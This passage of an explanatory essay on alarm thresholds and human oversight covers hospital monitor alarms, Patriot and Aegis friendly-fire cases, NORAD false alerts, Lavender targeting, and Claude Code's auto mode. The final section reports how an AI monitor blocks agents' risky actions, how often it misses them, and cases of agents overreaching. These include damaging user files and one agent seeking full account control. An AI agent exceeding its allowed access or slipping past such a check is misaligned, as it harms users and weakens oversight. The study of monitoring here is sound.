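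Almost all of this drop came from switching alarms off. Alarms of the types that the unit disabled, most of which were for premature beats, fell from about 30 per patient per day to fewer than 4. All other alarms together went from 58 to 56, so the changes to limits and delays had little effect on the total. The unit had also made one limit stricter as a safeguard. Since particular patterns of premature beats no longer set off an alarm, it lowered the number of premature beats per minute that would do so from 10 to 6.

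The nurses hardly changed their minds about alarms. The researchers compared 24 nurses' answers before and after, and counted a change of opinion as meaningful only if at least eight nurses shared it. No question reached that number. Almost all the nurses still agreed that needless alarms were frequent, disrupted care and reduced trust. The improvement from one alarm per patient every 16 minutes to one every 24 may have been too small to notice, or trust may take longer than a few weeks to recover. The study measured only alarm counts and opinions, so it doesn't show whether nurses responded faster or patients were safer.

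Larger reductions are possible. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) describes a hospital where critical alarms fell by 43% after it set up an alarm committee, involved the whole care team and trained staff widely. This figure also only counts alarms. Critical alarms are meant to bring staff immediately, so the fall is good news only if the hospital missed no more emergencies than before.

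Hospitals can also handle the same alarm in opposite ways. One alarm at UCSF signaled a fairly slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. It sounded 4,361 times in the month, and 95% of these alarms were false. None coincided with a cardiac arrest, and guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm, so UCSF silenced the alarm. Another hospital had raised the same alarm to the highest level so that nurses would see each one as it happened. UCSF had much better evidence for its choice, but the change removed just over 4,000 sounds a month, only about 1% of the total.

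Studies rarely measure harm to patients because doing so takes a very large number of them. In the UCSF units, 3.7% of patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If a hospital changed its alarm settings and that rate doubled, researchers would need about 600 patients in each group, before and after the change, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The five UCSF units together treated 461 patients in a month. Detecting an increase from 3.7% to 5% would take nearly 4,000 patients in each group. A single unit can count its alarms in a few weeks, but it could take years to find out that new settings had made its patients noticeably less safe.

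### Fewer alarms without more misses

The easiest way to reduce alarms is to widen the limits, but the monitor then detects fewer real problems or detects them later. Fidler and colleagues object that hospitals have widened limits without following up on safety. Switching an alarm off is the extreme case. On the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, the crew had worked for a year with a combustible-gas alarm system inhibited so that false alarms would not wake people at night. Ruskin and colleagues count this among the causes of the disaster.

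Adding a delay instead means that staff learn of real problems later, but it works well when false alarms are brief and real problems last. One UCSF unit used an alarm for changes in the heart tracing that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The standard criterion requires such a change to last at least a minute, and 91% of these alarms lasted less than that. Waiting a minute would have removed them without losing any event that met the criterion.

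For faster emergencies, the wait can do harm. Having the monitors wait 10 seconds before announcing ventricular tachycardia would have cut the number of true alarms from 168 to 25. A 30-second wait would have left only the 12 emergencies, but staff would have learned of each cardiac arrest half a minute late. The UCSF researchers rejected the 30-second wait as too extreme, and the hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology favoured 10 seconds.

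For low-oxygen alarms, the evidence supports combining a delay with a lower limit. Jacques and Williams cite a reduction of more than 80% in these alarms with a limit of 88% and a delay of 15 seconds. That figure seems to come from replaying stored data under different settings, in which case no nurse or patient experienced those settings. Mammone (2014), in *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, tested a lower limit and a longer delay in a real intensive care unit, with another unit as a control. Low-oxygen alarms became less frequent in the unit with the new settings and more frequent in the control unit. Mammone also recorded what happened to the patients and concludes that the change is safe, but a comparison of two units can rule out only a large increase in harm. Low-oxygen alarms did not become less frequent in the heart and transplant unit, which averaged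 oxygen readings over 10 seconds but did not lower the limit.

Mammone found that daily skin preparation and high-quality electrodes reduced neither the number of critical rhythm alarms nor the share of them that were false, although Jacques and Williams recommend proper skin preparation and daily electrode replacement to get a cleaner signal. This may be because poor signals cause few of the false alarms. In the UCSF recordings, only 9% of false rhythm alarms came with a poor signal, and most occurred because monitors misread a signal good enough for a person to interpret.

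Monitors that made better use of the signal would distinguish real emergencies from false ones more accurately, so hospitals could have fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart at UCSF, the researchers could see a heartbeat in at least one of the seven leads. Software that checked every lead could have avoided many of these alarms. Monitors also need staff to supply some information. Nurses had to switch on a special mode for the monitor to recognise a pacemaker's pulses, but they had done so for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

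Ruskin and colleagues describe a different remedy that engineers have proposed for nuclear power plants, where one fault can set off a flood of alarms. Group alarms combine several minor alarms into one, which the operator can open to see the details. This reduces interruptions without discarding any alarm, but an operator who doesn't open the group will know less than they would from separate alarms.

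Limits that suit the individual patient can both reduce alarms and improve detection. Fidler and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with an irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 140. With the default limits of 50 and 130, the monitor sounds constantly but gives no sign when treatment brings the rate down. With limits of 100 and 150, it would stay quiet at first, then sound if the patient got worse or the treatment succeeded. But someone has to choose these limits for each patient. The UCSF researchers suggest that monitors should detect the pattern and prompt the nurse to decide whether to raise the limit. This would add one alert, but it could have replaced thousands for the patient with 211 alarms an hour.

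## What have armed forces learned from rules set in advance?

A nurse can change a heart-rate limit that does not suit her patient, but an air-defence crew may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on the radar is an enemy missile. Armed forces therefore settle much of the decision beforehand. They program the criteria that make an object count as hostile, choose whether the system may fire by itself, and set rules for who must approve a shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries operating under such settings shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

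### What automatic mode leaves to the crew

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army introduced in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as their flight path and their response to an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should reply with the right code.

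John Hawley is an army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two ways of running it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which the semi-automatic and automatic modes are only one level apart. At level five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. When the operator is distracted or unsure, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode, so an enemy missile gets through, but it fires in automatic mode, so a false alarm becomes an attack.

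Automatic mode was also close to all-or-none. Hawley writes that it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. Crews used it against ballistic missiles because they thought the missiles were too fast for a person to handle each step.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The system queried the object and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

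Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types found around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) suggests that they were so broad because the army stations Patriot in many countries and wants it to recognise any threat there.

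Broad criteria work like a low threshold, and in this war they did more harm than good. All nine of the real targets that US units engaged were ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only thing they shot down after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have made them miss any of the real targets, although nobody could be certain of that beforehand.

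The aircraft's failure to reply had two causes. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code and an unencrypted one. The board concluded that the Tornado could not send the encrypted code because its IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit display did not show. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. Its crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them identify the aircraft.

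The crew did judge this case before firing the missile. The board estimates that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Even a minute would have helped little, because the crew had hardly any evidence that the software lacked. Both relied on the same missing reply, so the crew were the kind of weak check that Sorkin and Woods had described in 1985.

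Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. Delays also removed many false alarms in intensive care. But a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is approaching may die. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not covered false alarms.

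US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the missing reply on a failure in the aircraft, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the route that planners had given the aircraft. The crew had broken no rule, and most of what went wrong was in earlier decisions by other people.

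### The Hornet

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any engagement. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby, so the system could pick a target but not fire at it. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

A battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so any ready launcher could fire without a further order, and the first one available did. As the missile neared its expected target, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet flying back to its carrier. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

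Central Command's account is different. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the Hornet for a missile, and their agreement made all of them more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version somebody decided to fire, while in Hawley's the director did not realise he was firing. The published summary doesn't explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile, so we can't tell from it which account is right.

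On either account, the people involved had less evidence than the number of confirmations suggested, because the confirmations were not independent. If three observers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile, all three will do so one time in a million, but if the same interference misleads them all, it can happen one time in a hundred.

An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because he doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

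The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot, then forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This ended the false alarms, but Hawley points out that permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the new rule would have done.

### Software built for a different war

Hawley traces the trouble to the origin of the automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person had given Safeguard the go-ahead, the computer controlled the battle. That was reasonable for its purpose, because few harmless objects fly that high and a single missile that got through could destroy a city. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, friendly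 bombers and helicopters, where mistaken identity is far more likely.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles in the 2003 war. US batteries wrongly engaged two of those flights. If each flight counts as one harmless case, the false-alarm rate was about 0.005%, and few detectors in hospitals or AI companies have a rate close to that low. Even so, 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

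If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same number of flights, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of all engagements. The board says that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks like this but were a poor match for Iraq. The rate of 0.005% is only a rough guide, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The board estimates that there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

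The army initially recognized the danger, and its first instructions for Patriot told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies in which Hawley took part supported this. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles. Hawley says the apparent success made the army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks, but he could not interest the people who designed the system and its training.

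Later tests also showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Hawley reports that developers did not fully fix this, and that training and operating procedures did not cover the problem. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. Commanders chose automatic mode without understanding the assumptions about the airspace built into it, and crews believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

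Hawley's account is one in which he turned out to be right, and the part about Safeguard rests on one conversation. He also admits that specialists like him are good at predicting the kind of error but bad at predicting when or how often it will occur. But the British board and the Defense Science Board both found, independently of him, that the settings did not suit the war.

The settings also protected people. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The army could have kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles and spared the Tornado by tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, if anyone had treated these as separate choices.

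### Expertise, and how hard it was to get

Hawley and his team's main recommendations to the army in 2004 were to redesign the system and the operators' roles so that soldiers, not the software, made the final decision to fire, and to develop crews with much more expertise. The Defense Science Board likewise called for more operator control.

The army acted on the first of these. *Not by widgets alone*, another article by Hawley (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), explains that a new setting called Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent to each engagement. The setting does what commanders had wanted standby to do for their launchers, but avoids the problem the tactical director ran into.

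An operator's consent is a weak check if the operator has no basis for refusing. Hawley asked for expertise rather than training because crews had been trained on fixed drills. They could carry out the steps of an engagement quickly but had little practice in doubting what the screen showed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that found a similar gap. Officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become worse at keeping track of everything else in the air.

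Hawley wanted crews to spend years practising on hard and confusing cases with expert instructors. His team successfully demonstrated this kind of training. Afterwards, units could acquire the extra equipment, but the army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to other posts before they became proficient. In a later test of improved software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often.

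By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate. People are poor at watching for hours while nothing happens and then stepping in within seconds. He still supports automatic fire against a mass ballistic missile attack, which would overwhelm any crew that tried to approve each shot.

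### Seven conferences a day

The North American system for detecting a nuclear attack also produced many false alarms, but it required several human judgements between an alarm and any use of weapons. Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate. Satellites scanned for the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then scanned for the missile itself. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and three other command posts assessed anything suspicious in a telephone conference, which had three levels.

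| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

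Officers held about seven conferences a day. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the system, and that this balance was a continuing problem. The grades made a low threshold practical, because a false alarm at the first level took only some of a few officers' time. Only 4 of the 147 possible threats went any further. A falling piece of a rocket, simulated data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip caused those four.

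On 3 June 1980, a failed chip replaced zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent out. At 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Officers also phoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Staff at the command posts were soon convinced that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks.

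Unlike the Patriot crew, these officers could check the alarm against sensors that the fault had not affected, and they could take a first step that was easy to reverse, such as starting the bombers' engines. They also had more time, since a land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, though one from a submarine could have arrived much sooner.

Escalation rules still caused some trouble. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level set off preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

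The alarm recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. Until then, the Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, it required him in most conditions to compare NORAD's messages with data straight from the sensors before alerting them. NORAD also installed a display that showed what it was sending to others, which it had never been able to see before.

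Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the errors. Other records are less reassuring. On 9 November 1979, a technician mistakenly put a training tape of a Soviet attack into a NORAD computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that officers were sceptical from the start, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that radar sites detected no missiles. But the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. After the 1980 alarms, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

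The counts also cover only false alarms. No attack ever came, so the counts can't show whether the officers in the conferences would have recognised a real one in time. Hart and Goldwater worried about this, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

### Doctrine on Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, gives crews more detailed choices than Patriot's automatic mode did. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). Crews prepare "doctrine statements", which specify a kind of radar track, for example by its speed, height, direction and IFF reply, and how the system should respond. For some tracks the system can only help a person decide, and for others it can fire unless somebody intervenes. The captain controls which statements are active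 and can change them as the situation changes.

A ship can therefore require a human decision about anything that might be an airliner, while letting the system fire by itself at a fast missile skimming the waves. This is closer to the separate settings that would have helped over Kuwait. The people choosing the settings also know where the ship is and what is likely to be flying nearby, whereas the criteria that the Tornado matched were meant for the whole world. Hawley reports that when the army reformed Patriot, it tested a new command post modelled partly on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

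The best-known disasters involving Aegis ships came from people judging individual cases. In July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them.

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. One missile missed, and the other destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group and that its watch team did not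 understand the plan for that night's flights. The investigators judged the decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent.

These cases weaken the assumption that having a person decide on each target is more careful than automatic fire. The officers on the Gettysburg, much like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, had the final say but knew too little to use it well. The cases do not prove that automatic fire is safer, because the public record does not show how often crews have used it or with what results.

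### A movable cut-off in Gaza

Air-defence systems mostly aim at machines, but the Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported this in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

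The officers said the cut-off for counting someone as a militant changed. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. When the army used a broader definition, the system also marked people such as police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The officers said the army then approved the lists for general use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. As with Meta's filters, mistakes were probably most common just above the cut-off.

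Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, the check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male relative or a policeman. If this account is right, people exercised real judgement when they set the cut-off and decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, not when they checked each name. The officers also said that limits were set in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill, and that for a junior militant the limit was as high as 15 or 20.

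The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The army did not give an error rate or say how long analysts spend on each name. Those two figures would help most to settle the dispute, because spending 20 seconds checking a person's sex does not count as an independent examination.

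### Is judgement before the attack enough?

American policy allows people to use much of their judgement in advance. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Commanders can exercise judgement when they decide where, when and against what to use a weapon, and the weapon must stay within the time and area they intended. The directive also requires realistic testing and training. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but not operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massive attacks.

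Supporters of rules set in advance can point to the nine missiles over Iraq and to the mistakes of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. A rule that engineers have tested and a captain has thought about may be better than a frightened person's guess. In a mass attack, requiring approval for each shot would let some missiles through.

Hawley's experience suggests that such language can be too weak. Air-defence systems had long faced a similar requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice it could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console, a standard the Patriot crews of 2003 met.

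The British organisation Article 36 has called since 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, a term philosophers have since tried to define precisely. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Supporters of control over each attack argue that attackers can't make these judgments long beforehand, because they don't yet know who will be there. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons only with limits on their targets, area and duration of use, and only if people can supervise them and switch them off.

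The two sides are closer on missile defence than their slogans suggest. An "attack" can include many shots, so both might accept a captain activating a doctrine statement for the next ten minutes in waters the crew is watching. They disagree most about settings that stay in force while circumstances change, and about targets whose status depends on more than speed and height. A ballistic missile is a threat wherever it appears, but whether a man in Gaza is a lawful target depends on facts about him that a score may not capture and that can change, for example if he surrenders.

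Governments have been discussing such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts have called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, a phrase that could fit either side's position. The group works by consensus, so any country can block stricter wording. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted by 166 to 3 to hold more talks in New York.

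## What do people still decide when AI checks AI agents?

Programmers who use AI agents face a milder version of the choice between Patriot's two modes. They can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent act unless something stops it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous, and the user sees few prompts. Anthropic made the switch after testing whether the check protects users at least as well as their own approval decisions do.

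### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

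Of the 1,053 commands, testers refused 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They refused 6, which suggests that the commands the check missed were harder for people too. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

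People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed the same. Part of this drop may come from a change in who was still answering, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who could lose a week's work may read a command more carefully than someone paid to complete a task. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and these testers were professionals. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval catches little, but the 13.6% figure may not hold for a programmer at work.

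The testers may have been unable to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or they may have refused only when they were very sure. To find out which, we would need the share of harmless commands they refused, which Anthropic does not give. Real users refuse 3% of prompts, and nearly all of those prompts are probably harmless. If the testers behaved the same way, their d′ was only about 0.8. The check's d′ is about 3.9 if we use the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured earlier on its own employees' work. With a d′ of 0.8, people would have to refuse about two-thirds of harmless commands to catch 89% of the dangerous ones, so telling them to be more suspicious would not bring them close to the check. They would have to look more closely, or see something more informative than the command.

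Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent had done without the user explicitly asking for it. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live business database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, serious harm would make up a smaller share of them even if auto mode prevented no harm.

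### Commands and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Users could read every prompt carefully and still approve this many, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were harmful. The planted commands are better evidence of whether people read the prompts, since refusing was always the right answer.

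Claude can also present a plan before it starts a task, and users reject 39% of these plans. One likely reason is that a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. People who do this often think they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Because all 290 reports describe failures, they don't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to one.

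Another likely reason is that users know best whether a plan fits what they want, whereas recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge, which a model may have more of than the user. Anthropic's analysis of the check's errors supports this division of work. In most of the missed harmful actions that its engineers examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the check would accept this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

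A person who thinks carefully about the plan can therefore supply what the check lacks. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a precise instruction affects what it allows. According to the documentation, asking Claude to clean up a project does not authorise it to overwrite the history, but asking it to overwrite the history of a particular branch does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, similarly suggests that agents could confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only asking about single actions.

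People may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have just remembered a requirement, so the 39% does not show that they are good at spotting danger in plans. Testing whether they are would take an experiment like the one with the commands, but with a harmful step in some of the plans. An approved plan also protects the user only as far as the agent follows it.

### What users still set

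Overseeing an agent has always involved more than approving its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which researchers identified four ways developers oversee agents: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the results. Developers can still do all four in auto mode. The table shows the main controls that Anthropic describes in its documentation.

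| What people set | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trusted places | Tell the check which code stores, cloud storage and web domains belong to the organisation |
| Allow rules | Let through kinds of action that the check would otherwise stop |
| Ask rules | Make the agent wait for a person every time it wants to do a certain thing |
| Ordinary prohibitions | Block a kind of action unless the user specifically asks for it or an allow rule covers it |
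| Absolute prohibitions | Block a kind of action even if the user asks for it |

Auto mode comes with settings for most of these. By default it trusts only the current project and the online copies linked to it. One absolute prohibition covers sending code or passwords to outsiders, and users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can set rules for all their programmers, but a programmer's allow rule can override a company's ordinary prohibition. A company that wants a firm boundary has to make the prohibition absolute.

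Users write the check's rules in plain English instead of setting a number, and the documentation advises them to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. Anthropic mostly decides how readily the check blocks actions in general, because it wrote the fixed part of the check's instructions. It also accepted more missed harmful actions in exchange for fewer false alarms, on behalf of everyone who uses the default. In an early version, the quick first step alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. With the slower second step added, the check missed 17% and wrongly stopped 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second step avoids about 780 false alarms for each additional miss.

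Anthropic can block more actions because most alerts go to the agent, not to a person. When the check blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually looks for a safer way to continue. In one case inside the company, Claude had to set up access for reading bills and tried to assign a role with full control of the account, but the check stopped it. If such a block is a mistake, the agent usually just has to try again, and no person has to deal with it. This lowers C, the cost of acting on a false alarm in Pauker and Kassirer's formula, and so justifies a lower threshold.

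Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running unattended, it stops instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so few people would reach that limit by chance if the errors were independent. In practice the errors cluster. According to the documentation, repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean that nobody has told the check to trust it. The user will therefore often need to correct a setting, not stop a dangerous agent. In the other cases, the user goes back to reviewing commands one by one, which the testers did badly, although three blocks in a row are a good reason to read the next command closely.

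### How broad people's own rules are

When users set their own thresholds, many set them so high that hardly anything raised an alert. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule, which lets shell commands (text instructions that control a computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect removed the prompts. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had in effect removed them. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

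At some point, 62% of users had also either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Auto mode adds protection to those sessions. While it is on, it also suspends the broadest allow rules, so Anthropic overrides a threshold that the user chose. The company evidently regards these rules as a way to stop interruptions, not as a considered judgement about risk. Users' behaviour fits that reading, because someone who wanted to avoid prompts about harmless tests could have written a narrow rule that covered only those tests.

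How much freedom an agent gets also depends heavily on who is using it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that this freedom varied more between developers than between activities, although an action's risks depend more on what the agent is doing than on who asked for it. The study recommends that teams agree on which actions need approval instead of leaving this to individual habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends basing human approval requirements on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing them only once an agent has proved reliable.

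*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that writing rules in advance did not make people stricter. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

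People with standing rules had the lowest blocking rate, 20.1 percentage points below people who had to approve each action and 14.5 points below the automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when the prompt appeared, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

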